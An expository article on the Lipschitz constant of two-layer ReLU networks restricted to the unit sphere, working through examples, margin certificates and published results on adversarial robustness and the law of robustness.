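# The Lipschitz constant on the sphere as a measure of neural network robustness

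## Two-layer networks, adversarial examples and the idea of a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest possible ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 3, shifting any input by 0.1 in any direction shifts the output by at most 0.3. Researchers use the constant to measure robustness, which is how stable a network's answers are when somebody deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Much of the theory is restricted to inputs of length 1, which form the unit sphere, and concerns how small the constant can be there for a network of a given size. It mostly covers the simplest useful networks, which have a single layer of neurons between input and output.

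### Two-layer networks

An input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness values of the pixels in a picture. Its Euclidean norm ‖x‖ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, and ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. The unit sphere S^(d−1) consists of all x with ‖x‖ = 1. A two-layer network with k neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ψ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x + b_k).

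Neuron j has its own weight vector w_j, which is also a list of d numbers. The dot product w_j·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The neuron adds a number b_j, called its bias, to this dot product and then applies a fixed one-variable function ψ, called the activation. The network multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight a_j and adds up the products. The two layers are the row of neurons and this final sum. Some authors call this a "shallow network" or a "network with one hidden layer". Each neuron has d + 2 adjustable numbers, so the network has p = k(d + 2) parameters.

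The usual activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A network small enough to evaluate by hand has d = 2 and k = 2. With (u, v) for the input, let

f(u, v) = ReLU(2u − 1) − 2 ReLU(v).

One neuron has weights (2, 0), bias −1 and output weight 1; the other has weights (0, 1), bias 0 and output weight −2. The points (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both lie on the unit circle. At the first, the neurons give ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) = 0, so f = 0.6. At the second, they give 0.2 and 0.8, so f = 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4. The first neuron switches on at the line u = 1/2 and the second at the line v = 0. These lines cut the plane into four regions. The graph of f is a flat, possibly tilted, sheet over each region, and its slope changes only at the lines, which are the kinks of the network. With d > 2 inputs, the lines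 become hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces of dimension d − 1.

A network with one output can sort inputs into two classes by the sign of that output. The margin is then the output's distance from 0, which is 0.6 at the first of the two points above and 1.4 at the second. Networks that sort pictures into many classes have one output per class and pick the class with the largest output. Their margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest outputs, as defined in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024).

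### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a comfortable margin does not guarantee that a network's answer is safe from small changes to the input. The researchers took images that a trained network classified correctly, chose a wrong label in advance, and used an optimisation procedure to find a very small change to the pixels that made the network give that label. The best-known pictures in the paper show ordinary photographs next to altered copies that look the same to a person, all of which the network labelled "ostrich".

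Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. They also found that an image built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data. The effect was therefore hard to attribute to an accident of one training run.

Robustness to small changes remains a problem after more than a decade of work, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "largely unsolved". *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares classifiers from 2018 to 2024 on CIFAR-10, a standard test on small photographs. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack. Large commercial models that read images are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used subtly altered pictures to mislead GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with success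 rates of up to 97%.

### The steepest slope

An adversarial example is a pair of inputs that lie close together while the outputs lie far apart. The Lipschitz constant puts a number on exactly that. For a function f and a set of inputs, it is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of distinct points x and y in the set. (If the ratio creeps towards a limit without reaching it, the limit counts as the largest value.)

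For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. Take g(t) = ReLU(t) − 3 ReLU(t − 1), which is 0 up to t = 0, rises with slope 1 until t = 1, and then falls with slope −2. Between t = 1 and t = 2, g drops from 1 to −1, so the size of the change in g divided by the change in t is 2. Between t = 0 and t = 2, g goes from 0 to −1, and the ratio is 1/2 because the rise cancels part of the fall. Each such ratio is the size of an average slope, which cannot exceed the steepest slope between the two points. The Lipschitz constant of g on the whole line is therefore 2. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is 1, so the constant depends on the set where it is measured.

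When f has d inputs, its slope at a point depends on the direction. The gradient ∇f(x), the list of the d partial derivatives, points in the direction of steepest climb, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length. Luo (2025) starts from this standard fact in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*.

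Along the straight line from y to x, the slope of f at each point is the dot product of the gradient with the direction of travel, which is never more than the gradient's length. The output therefore changes by at most ‖x − y‖ times the largest gradient length in the region, so the Lipschitz constant cannot be larger than that gradient length. It cannot be smaller either, because a very short step from any point along its gradient changes the output by almost exactly ‖∇f‖ times the length of the step. ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, but the argument still works. A segment that crosses kinks can be split into finitely many pieces, and adding the bounds for the pieces gives the bound for the whole segment. A segment that runs along a kink can be shifted slightly to move it off the kink.

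For the two-neuron network above, the four regions have gradients (2, −2), (2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 0). The first is the longest, with length √8 ≈ 2.83, so this is the Lipschitz constant on the whole plane. The points (1, 1) and (2, 0) attain it, because the outputs there are −1 and 3, a difference of 4 over a distance of √2.

The argument needs a convex region because the straight walk between two points has to stay inside it. On a thin strip bent into a C, for example, the distance f along the strip from one tip has a slope of about 1 everywhere. But the two tips nearly touch, and f differs between them by the full length of the strip, so the change in f divided by the distance between the tips is far larger than 1. The unit sphere is not convex either, since the straight line between two of its points passes through the inside, so the gradient rule needs some adjustment there.

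Because the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of points, a single steep spot determines it, however gentle the function is elsewhere. For this reason, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) call it "a natural measure for the worst-case robustness" in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*. They add that a small constant may imply that no adversarial examples exist, while a large one only suggests that they might.

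### Bounds layer by layer

Listing all the regions, which is easy for a network with two neurons, is infeasible for one with millions. A method that needs less computation treats the network as a sequence of simple steps. If one step can enlarge distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by a factor of at most 2, together they can enlarge distances by a factor of at most 6. In general, the Lipschitz constant of the whole sequence is at most the product of the constants of its steps.

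For a two-layer ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant of each step is easy to find. The first step sends x to Wx + b, where the rows of the matrix W are the weight vectors w₁, …, w_k and b is the list of biases. The biases cancel when we subtract one output of this step from another, so its constant depends only on W. It is the operator norm ‖W‖_op (also called the spectral norm), which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU has constant 1 because it never increases the distance between two numbers. The final sum, with output weights a = (a₁, …, a_k), has constant ‖a‖. Multiplying these constants shows that the network's constant is at most ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op.

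In the two-neuron example, W doubles the u-coordinate and leaves the v-coordinate unchanged, so ‖W‖_op = 2. The output weights are (1, −2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. The product is 4.47, well above the true value of 2.83. It is too large because the product rule assumes that the worst case of each link coincides with the worst case of the next. Here, W stretches most in the u-direction, which feeds the neuron with output weight 1, while the output weight that is larger in magnitude belongs to the other neuron.

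In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues computed such an upper bound for each layer of a deep image network, to see where an instability could arise. The bounds multiply across layers, so eight layers that can each stretch a difference threefold give a bound of 3⁸ = 6,561 for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues also warned against reading too much into large bounds, which do not show that any adversarial example exists. A small enough bound does guarantee that slight changes cannot flip an answer with a decent margin. Even for the two-neuron network, the bound is more than 50% above the true value, and the gap can widen with each added layer.

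### Random data and the question of size

A network whose weights are all 0 has Lipschitz constant 0 but is useless. Robustness is nontrivial only when the network must also fit some data. Given n inputs x₁, …, x_n with labels y₁, …, y_n, a network f interpolates the data if f(x_i) = y_i for every i.

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) defined a standard kind of data for studying this, which they call generic. Each input is an independent, uniformly random point on the unit sphere, and a fair coin decides whether its label is +1 or −1. They also allow a similar version in which the d coordinates of each input are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of such an input is 1 on average, and is almost always very near 1 when d is large.

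Coin-flip labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. A function that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of exactly 1 on labels of ±1, and no function has a lower expected error on fresh data. A network whose training error is clearly below 1 has therefore memorised some of the noise, and several of the theorems about robustness require only this partial memorisation.

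In high dimension, a smooth function can fit random labels because random points on the sphere are far apart. If n is at most some fixed power of d, then with high probability every pair of points is at least a distance of 1 apart. Two labels differ by at most 2, so no pair forces the ratio of label difference to distance above 2. Bubeck and colleagues note that a function with a modest, fixed Lipschitz constant passes through all the points. If every network of a certain size that fits the data has a much larger Lipschitz constant, the data alone cannot explain the difference.

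The Lipschitz constant on the unit sphere, or sphere constant, entered the literature on network size through a question from Bubeck and colleagues: "does a model have to be larger for it to be robust?" Earlier theory had studied how much computing time or how many training examples robustness requires, and experiments had suggested that larger networks help. Bubeck and colleagues made the question precise for two-layer networks by measuring size in neurons and robustness by the sphere constant. They conjectured that a network with far fewer neurons than data points can interpolate generic data only if its sphere constant is large. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved this conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation.

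## How the constant is defined and calculated on the unit sphere

The sphere constant of a function f is its Lipschitz constant over pairs of points on the unit sphere. The distance between two points is measured in a straight line through the inside of the sphere. Bubeck and colleagues state their conjecture with this definition, and Shmalo uses it in the proof. It is also the usual definition in pure mathematics, for instance in *The homogeneous decomposition of dually translation invariant valuations on Lipschitz functions* (2024).

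### Straight lines and arcs

The other natural distance is the length of the shortest path along the surface, which is an arc of a great circle. On a sphere of radius 1, this length equals the angle θ between the two points, in radians. The straight line between them has length 2 sin(θ/2). For points 60 degrees apart, the arc has length 1.05 and the straight line has length 1. At 90 degrees the lengths are 1.57 and 1.41, and for opposite points they are π and 2.

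The ratio of arc to straight-line distance therefore grows from 1 for neighbouring points to π/2 ≈ 1.57 for opposite ones. *GeoDM* (2025), a machine-learning paper on condensing datasets, includes a short proof that the ratio never exceeds π/2. Between 0 and π/2, the sine curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, so sin s ≥ 2s/π. Setting s = θ/2 shows that the straight-line distance is at least 2/π times the arc.

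Distance along the surface is longer than straight-line distance, so the constant for surface distance is at most the sphere constant. The sphere constant is at most π/2 times the constant for surface distance. The function f(x) that gives the angle between x and the north pole reaches this bound. Its constant for surface distance is 1, but between the two poles it changes by π over a straight-line distance of 2, so its sphere constant is π/2.

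### The tangential gradient

On a convex region the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient. The sphere needs a different rule, because a point on it can only move sideways. At a point x of the sphere, the gradient ∇f(x) splits into a radial part, (x·∇f(x))x, which points straight out or in, and the remainder, which lies along the surface. The remainder is the tangential gradient, and in matrix notation it is

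(I − xxᵀ)∇f(x) = ∇f(x) − (x·∇f(x))x.

The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the tangential gradient is ‖∇f(x)‖² − (x·∇f(x))².

The Lipschitz constant for *surface* distance is the largest length of the tangential gradient over the points of the sphere where f has a gradient. The argument for convex regions also works on the sphere, with great circles replacing straight segments, because movement along a great circle is always in a tangential direction. *Nonsmooth analysis and Hamilton-Jacobi equations on Riemannian manifolds* proves the rule for curved spaces in general, and *Wave thermalization and its implications for nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2017), a physics paper, states it for spheres.

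T denotes the largest length of the gradient's tangential part on the sphere. The sphere constant lies between T and 1.57 T. It also cannot exceed the constant on the whole space, because the whole space contains every pair of points on the sphere. Sometimes these bounds determine the sphere constant exactly. For example, the two-neuron network ReLU(2u − 1) − 2 ReLU(v) has gradient (2, −2) at the point (0.71, 0.71) of the unit circle. That gradient is perpendicular to the vector (0.71, 0.71), so it is entirely tangential and T is at least √8 ≈ 2.83. The constant on the whole plane is also 2.83, so the sphere constant is 2.83 too.

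Leaving out the points without a gradient matters more than it may seem. Geuchen and colleagues give the example

f(u, v) = −ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) + ReLU(2u − v).

The first two terms add up to v − u, so their kinks on the line u = v cancel and f is smooth there wherever u > 0. But a program that takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0 switches both neurons off on that line and returns the gradient (2, −1), whose length, √5 ≈ 2.24, is greater than the true Lipschitz constant on the plane, √2 ≈ 1.41.

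### Linear maps and single neurons

For a linear map f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere. At any x on the sphere perpendicular to w, the gradient is entirely tangential, so T = ‖w‖. The Lipschitz constant on the whole space is also ‖w‖, so restricting a linear map to the sphere does not lower its constant.

For a neuron with a bias, the constant can be much smaller on the sphere than on the whole space. Take f(x) = α ReLU(u·x − t), where u has length 1 and 0 ≤ t < 1. On the sphere, this neuron is active only where u·x > t, which is a round cap centred at u. Its full gradient in the cap is αu, so its constant on the whole space is |α|. The tangential gradient has length |α|√(1 − (u·x)²). This is zero at the centre of the cap, where u is perpendicular to the sphere, and increases towards |α|√(1 − t²) at the rim.

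In this case the factor π/2 turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose two points of the cap lie on the same great circle through u, at angles φ₁ and φ₂ from it. Their outputs differ by

|α| · |cos φ₁ − cos φ₂| = 2|α| sin((φ₁ + φ₂)/2) · |sin((φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|,

and their straight-line distance is 2|sin((φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|. The ratio is |α| times the sine of the average angle, which cannot exceed its value at the rim. Points on different great circles through u lie further apart for the same outputs, and points outside the cap do no better than points on the rim. So the sphere constant is exactly |α|√(1 − t²).

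Shmalo checked this numerically for d = 8, choosing α = 1/√(1 − t²) so that the constant should be 1. The measured constant was 1.000 for each of five values of t from 0 to 0.999. At t = 0.999, α is about 22.4, so the neuron is about 22 times as steep on the whole space as on the sphere, and this ratio grows without limit as t approaches 1.

### Networks without biases

If every bias is 0, a ReLU network satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ > 0, because doubling the input doubles every neuron's output. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x·∇f(x) = f(x). On the unit sphere, then, the outward slope is just the value of the function, and the squared gradient splits as

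‖∇f(x)‖² = ‖(I − xxᵀ)∇f(x)‖² + f(x)².

The gradient of such a network does not change along a ray from the origin, so every gradient that occurs anywhere in space also occurs on the sphere. If T is the largest length of the gradient's tangential part on the sphere and M is the largest absolute value of the output there, the Lipschitz constant on the whole space is at most √(T² + M²). For example, if T = 3 and the outputs on the sphere lie between −1 and 1, the constant is at most √10 ≈ 3.16. Geuchen and colleagues point out that earlier work on random networks relied on zero biases to reduce the problem on the whole space to one on the sphere.

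The formula also implies that a bias-free network's full gradient has length at least 1 wherever the network outputs +1 or −1 on the sphere, even if the function is flat along the surface at that point.

### A network that is smooth only on the sphere

Biases can drive the sphere and the whole space much further apart. Bubeck and colleagues use the network

f(x) = 10y₁ ReLU(x₁·x − 0.9) + … + 10y_n ReLU(x_n·x − 0.9)

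to fit n generic data points x_i with labels y_i = ±1, giving each point its own neuron. Neuron i is on only in a cap around x_i with an angular radius of about 26 degrees. Two such caps overlap only if x_i·x_j is above 0.62. In high dimension random points are close to perpendicular, so with high probability all the caps are disjoint.

Within one cap, the single-neuron formula with |α| = 10 and t = 0.9 gives 10√0.19 ≈ 4.36. The network is 0 outside the caps, so the steepest slope along the surface is 4.36, and the general factor of π/2 bounds the sphere constant by 6.85. A calculation with angles like the one for a single neuron shows that the ratio of output difference to distance is also at most 4.36 for points in different caps. The exact sphere constant is therefore 4.36, regardless of n.

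Bubeck and colleagues call the network "10-Lipschitz on the sphere", which is correct, but the network's Lipschitz constant on the sphere is smaller than 10. The constant is 10 on the unit ball, the set of points at most 1 from the origin. Moving from 0.9x_i to x_i raises the absolute value of the output from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 10. When the caps are disjoint, at most one neuron is active at any point of the ball, so the output never changes faster than this.

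Far from the origin, the gradient is much larger than on the sphere. At a point Re, where e is a unit vector chosen without looking at the data and R is very large, neuron i is on when x_i·e > 0.9/R. This threshold is practically 0, so about half of the neurons are on. The gradient is then 10 times the sum of y_i x_i over roughly n/2 data points. Because the labels are independent coin flips, the cross terms in the squared length of this sum cancel on average, so the sum has a length of about √(n/2). For n = 10,000, the gradient has a length of about 10√5,000 ≈ 700, which is about 160 times the sphere constant.

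Little of this steepness comes from the radial direction. Including that direction, by going from the sphere to the unit ball, raises the constant from 4.36 to 10. The rest of the increase comes from thousands of neurons switching on together, which doesn't happen at any point on the sphere.

The estimate of 700 uses a typical direction, but Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every two-layer ReLU network. Let v be the vector a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k, which is the gradient the network would have if every neuron were on. Far out in the direction of v, the neurons with w_j·v > 0 are on, and far out in the opposite direction, those with w_j·v < 0 are on. The slopes of f at the two ends of this line add up to ‖v‖, so at least one of them has size ‖v‖/2 or more. In the cap network, v is 10 times the sum of all y_i x_i and has length about 10√n = 1,000, so the whole-space constant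 is at least about 500.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, extend the point to any depth, showing that the whole-space constant of a ReLU network is never smaller than that of the same network with its biases set to 0. This is because f(Rx)/R has the same whole-space constant as f(x) for every R, and as R grows, the effect of the biases shrinks to zero and the function approaches the bias-free network. Biases therefore cannot make a network smoother on the whole space, although they alone keep the cap network smooth on the sphere.

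With one neuron for each of the n data points, the cap network's Lipschitz constant on the sphere stays at 4.36 however large n becomes. Its constant over the whole space grows like √n, so whether the network counts as smooth depends on where the inputs can lie.

### Which theorem uses which set

A larger set contains more pairs of points, so the constant on the sphere is at most the constant on the unit ball, which is at most the constant on the whole space. A lower bound on the constant is therefore strongest when proved on the sphere, and an upper bound is strongest when proved on the whole space.

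The main results do not all take the Lipschitz constant over the same set. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a lower bound on the constant over the whole space for a broad class of models with bounded weights. The table lists their result with the others and shows how the two examples behave on each set.

| Set of inputs | One neuron, α > 0 | Cap network, n = 10,000 | Results stated for this set |
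|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | α√(1 − t²) | 4.36 | Conjectures and constructions of Bubeck and colleagues; lower bound of Shmalo for data on the sphere |
| Unit ball | α | 10 | Lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues for polynomial activations |
| Whole space | α | about 700 or more | Other lower bounds of Bubeck and colleagues; Bubeck and Sellke; random networks in Geuchen and colleagues and Dirksen and colleagues |

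For Gaussian data, Shmalo uses a fourth set, the ball of radius 2, because Gaussian inputs have a length near 1 but not exactly 1 and so don't lie on the unit sphere. Each input falls outside the ball with probability at most e^(−d/2). Because the ball is convex, the constant there is calculated from the full gradient.

For networks with polynomial activations, a theorem may need to use the Lipschitz constant on the unit ball rather than on the sphere or the whole space. For example, with ψ(t) = t², a network of d neurons whose weight vectors are the coordinate directions computes ‖x‖². This function has the same value everywhere on the sphere, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. On the unit ball, its Lipschitz constant is 2. On the whole space, it has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope keeps growing, so a whole-space lower bound would be trivial for such networks. The proof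 by Bubeck and colleagues uses the values of f along a line through the origin, which includes points inside the ball.

Bubeck and colleagues describe replacing the sphere by the whole space as a "mild weakening" of their conjecture. The cap network suggests that it is not always mild, because the sphere constant could be below 5 even if the whole-space constant were proved to exceed 500. However, the proofs of some whole-space theorems establish more than the theorems state. In one such proof, Bubeck and colleagues compare pairs of data points with opposite labels and look for a steep spot on the straight segment between them. For data on the sphere, that segment stays inside the unit ball, so the same proof bounds the constant on the ball.

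Bubeck and Sellke's bound applies in full to the Lipschitz constant on the sphere when the data lie on the sphere. Their argument uses the constant only to control how the values of f spread over random data points. Any function with constant L on the sphere extends to the whole space with the same L, so the argument can use that extension instead of the network's own values away from the sphere.

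Experimenters can also mix up the two gradients. Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on random labels and recorded the longest *full* gradient at 1,000 random Gaussian points to approximate the longest full gradient on the sphere. Even the exact maximum on the sphere would overstate the slope along the surface wherever the gradient has a radial part. For the cap network, it would be 10 instead of 4.36. Shmalo recorded the tangential gradient at points on the sphere, which matches the conjecture more closely.

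### Inputs of length √d

Some papers place the data on a sphere of radius √d. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) prefer this radius in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* because it suits images. If each of an image's d pixels has a value in a fixed range, the length of the vector of pixel values grows like √d.

Dividing a function's Lipschitz constant on the unit sphere by √d gives the constant of the matching function on the larger sphere, which has radius √d. If f is the function on the unit sphere, the matching function is g(z) = f(z/√d), which has the same outputs over distances √d times as large. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d = 784 and √d = 28, so a constant of 4.36 on the unit sphere becomes 0.156. A constant of 1 counts as small on the unit sphere but large on the larger sphere, where it corresponds to a unit-sphere constant of 28.

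Bombari and colleagues avoid the dependence on input scale by measuring ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖, which they call the sensitivity at z. Rescaling the inputs multiplies the first factor and divides the second by the same number, so the product doesn't change. To first order, it measures how far the output can move when an attacker changes the input by a given fraction of its length. On the unit sphere, where ‖z‖ = 1, it equals the length of the full gradient. They evaluate it at a random test input, whereas the Lipschitz constant is determined by the worst-case input.

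The conversion assumes that the first-layer weights are divided by √d to compensate for the longer inputs. If the cap network instead received inputs of length √d with its weights unchanged, x_i·x would be roughly standard Gaussian for a random input x and would exceed 0.9 for about 18% of the neurons. With n = 10,000, a typical input would activate about 1,800 neurons, and the gradient there would have length about 430.

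## What the constant says about adversarial examples

### The margin guarantee

Let f be a network with one output, x a point on the unit sphere, m = |f(x)| the margin there, and L the sphere constant. Then no point on the sphere within distance m/L of x has an output of the opposite sign. If the output at a point x′ on the sphere has the opposite sign, it differs from f(x) by more than m. By the definition of L, it differs by at most L‖x − x′‖, so x′ is more than m/L away from x. The output can reach 0 at a distance of exactly m/L.

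The two-neuron network ReLU(2u − 1) − 2 ReLU(v) has sphere constant 2.83 and output 0.6 at the point (0.8, −0.6), so the guaranteed radius there is 0.6/2.83 = 0.21. The nearest point of the circle where the output falls to 0 is (0.5, −0.87), which is 0.40 away. The guarantee covers only about half of the safe distance because the steepest part of the circle, around (0.71, 0.71), is far from (0.8, −0.6). The cap network, which fits labels of ±1 with a sphere constant of 4.36, has a guaranteed radius of 1/4.36 = 0.23 at each data point. Its output reaches 0 at the rim of the cap, 0.45 away.

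*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls such a radius a certificate. For a classifier with one score per class, the paper computes the certificate by dividing the gap between the two highest scores by √2 L, where L bounds the change in the whole list of scores. The factor √2 is needed because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. If the list of scores moves by a length of 1, each of the two can change by about 0.71, which narrows the gap by about 1.41.

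A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. The bound is exact only if the output falls at the full rate L all the way to that input. The certificate covers only the stability of the answer, so a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues point out.

### Perturbations that leave the sphere

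An attacker who alters pixels has no reason to keep the input at length 1, and the sphere constant does not limit how much the output can change off the sphere. In the cap network, a step of 0.1 from a data point towards the origin brings the output to 0, although the guaranteed radius on the sphere is 0.23. If the input is a picture, this step dims it by 10%.

Rescaling every input to length 1 before it enters the network closes this gap. The classifier becomes g(z) = f(z/‖z‖). Suppose the attacker moves x to a point z at distance δ < 1. The angle θ between x and z satisfies sin θ ≤ δ, with equality when the line from the origin through z is tangent to the ball of radius δ around x. After rescaling, the attacked input is 2 sin(θ/2) away from x, which is at most √2 δ. The sign is safe for every z closer to x than m/(√2 L), provided that m/(√2 L) ≤ 1.

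The guarantee loses a factor of √2 for attacks with δ near 1, but very little for short ones. In the cap network, the exact formula lowers the guaranteed radius from 0.229 to 0.228. Dimming the image now has no effect, and the shortest attack that brings the output to 0 has length 0.44.

Rescaling discards the length of the input, so the network gives the same output for a dim picture and a brighter copy. Where that difference matters, the guarantee has to use the Lipschitz constant on a larger set that contains the attacked inputs.

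### The scale of the output

Multiplying all the output weights of a network by 100 multiplies its Lipschitz constant L by 100. The sign of the output stays the same at every input, so the adversarial examples do not change. Each margin m also grows by a factor of 100, which leaves m/L unchanged. L alone therefore cannot measure robustness unless the scale of the output is fixed.

Standard training can make the problem acute. Classifiers often learn by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which keeps falling as a correct output grows. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky about two-layer ReLU networks trained on this loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, its weights grow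 without limit while their proportions settle down, so L goes to infinity even though the network's decisions converge.

Labels of ±1 remove the ambiguity, because a network that interpolates them has margin 1 at every data point. Its guaranteed radius there is 1/L, so two such networks can be compared by their constants. A close fit gives a similar guarantee at most data points. If the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the data points can have outputs 0.5 or more away from their labels, and all the others have margins above 0.5.

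Conversely, if two data points with labels +1 and −1 are a distance δ apart, an interpolating network changes by 2 over that distance, so L ≥ 2/δ. If they are 0.1 apart, then L ≥ 20, whatever the size of the network. Generic high-dimensional data almost never contain a pair this close.

Without a limit on network size, nothing beyond the distance between the classes stands in the way of a small constant. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, consider two classes at least 2r apart and the function

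f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

Neither distance can change by more than the length of the step, so f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. The function f is at least 1 on the positive class and at most −1 on the negative class, so every data point has a safe radius of r, half the separation. If the closest pair of points from opposite classes is exactly 2r apart, the bound L ≥ 2/δ implies that no function with these labels could have a smaller constant.

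Yang and colleagues also measured the separation between classes in real image collections, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. In two other collections, the separation also exceeded the usual attack size once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images were removed. Classes that nearly touch are therefore unlikely to explain why trained image classifiers are fragile.

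### Steep places far from the data

A small L proves that data points with a decent margin are safe. A large L proves only that the function is steep somewhere. Take the cap network and add one more neuron,

22,400 ReLU(u·x − 0.999),

where u is a unit vector nearly perpendicular to all the data points. By the formula for a single neuron, its sphere constant is 22,400 × 0.0447 ≈ 1,000. The neuron is active only within 2.6 degrees of u, so nothing changes near the data, and each data point is exactly as safe as before. The guaranteed radius nevertheless drops from 0.23 to 0.001. In 100 dimensions, a random point of the sphere lands in the new spike with a probability below 10^(−130).

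The same caution applies to theorems showing that L must be large. They establish that the network is steep somewhere, but one has to check the proof to learn whether that is near the data. Geuchen and colleagues distinguish their own worst-case results, which cover all inputs, from work proving that a fixed input to a random network has an adversarial example nearby.

The usual reply is to measure steepness only near the inputs that matter. Yang and colleagues define the local constant of f at x with radius r as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over the points x′ within r of x. The proof of the margin guarantee still works with this constant, and the safe radius is r or the margin divided by the local constant, whichever is smaller. At the point (0.8, −0.6), the two-neuron network has a local constant of 1.50 on the part of the circle within 0.4. Using this instead of the sphere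 constant raises the certificate from 0.21 to 0.40, which is practically the true distance.

This precision takes more computation, because a local constant must be computed separately for every input, including each one the network receives after training. Once a global constant is known, certifying an input takes one evaluation of the network. Exact local answers are also hard to compute. Brau and colleagues recall that deciding whether a ReLU network gives the same answer throughout a given neighbourhood is NP-complete, so no method is fast on all large networks unless P = NP. Researchers often follow gradients to search for steep spots instead, but this can miss the steepest one, so it may underestimate the local constant and provides no guarantee.

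Small local constants around the training points also do not guarantee small constants around new inputs. A global constant holds everywhere, but the margin at a new input may be too small to make it very useful.

### The choice of norm

So far the size of a perturbation has meant its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. Many attacks on images use the ℓ∞ norm instead, which is the largest change in any single pixel value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel value by that limit, so the perturbation can have a large Euclidean length even when each change is small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of d = 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 0.031 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.031√3,072 ≈ 1.7, while changing only one gives a length of 0.031.

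A network's steepness with respect to ℓ∞ is determined by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries, which can differ greatly from the Euclidean constant. For example, the linear map that returns the first pixel value has constant 1 in both norms. The linear map whose d weights all equal 1/√d also has Euclidean constant 1, but its ℓ∞ constant is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The sphere constant is the same for both maps, although small changes spread over the whole image can move the second map's output about 55 times as far as the first's.

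A Euclidean guarantee with radius R still implies an ℓ∞ guarantee with radius R/√d, since a perturbation's Euclidean length is at most √d times its largest absolute entry. This conversion is competitive despite the smaller radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that reached the best certified ℓ∞ robustness by converting Euclidean guarantees. Neither norm covers everything an attacker might do. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees can be a very large change in both norms.

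### Local constants and accuracy in trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested whether smoother networks resist attacks better. They trained image classifiers with several methods and attacked the test images with a ten-step gradient search. They used a similar search to look for the steepest change in the scores within the attack radius of each test image, then averaged the results into one local constant per network. The table gives some of their figures for CIFAR-10, with attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.031.

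| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Average local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES (penalises changes in the output under attack), strongest setting | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

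The pattern was even clearer on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The local constant fell from 32,229 with ordinary training to 201 with TRADES, and accuracy under attack rose from 7.89% to 82.13%.

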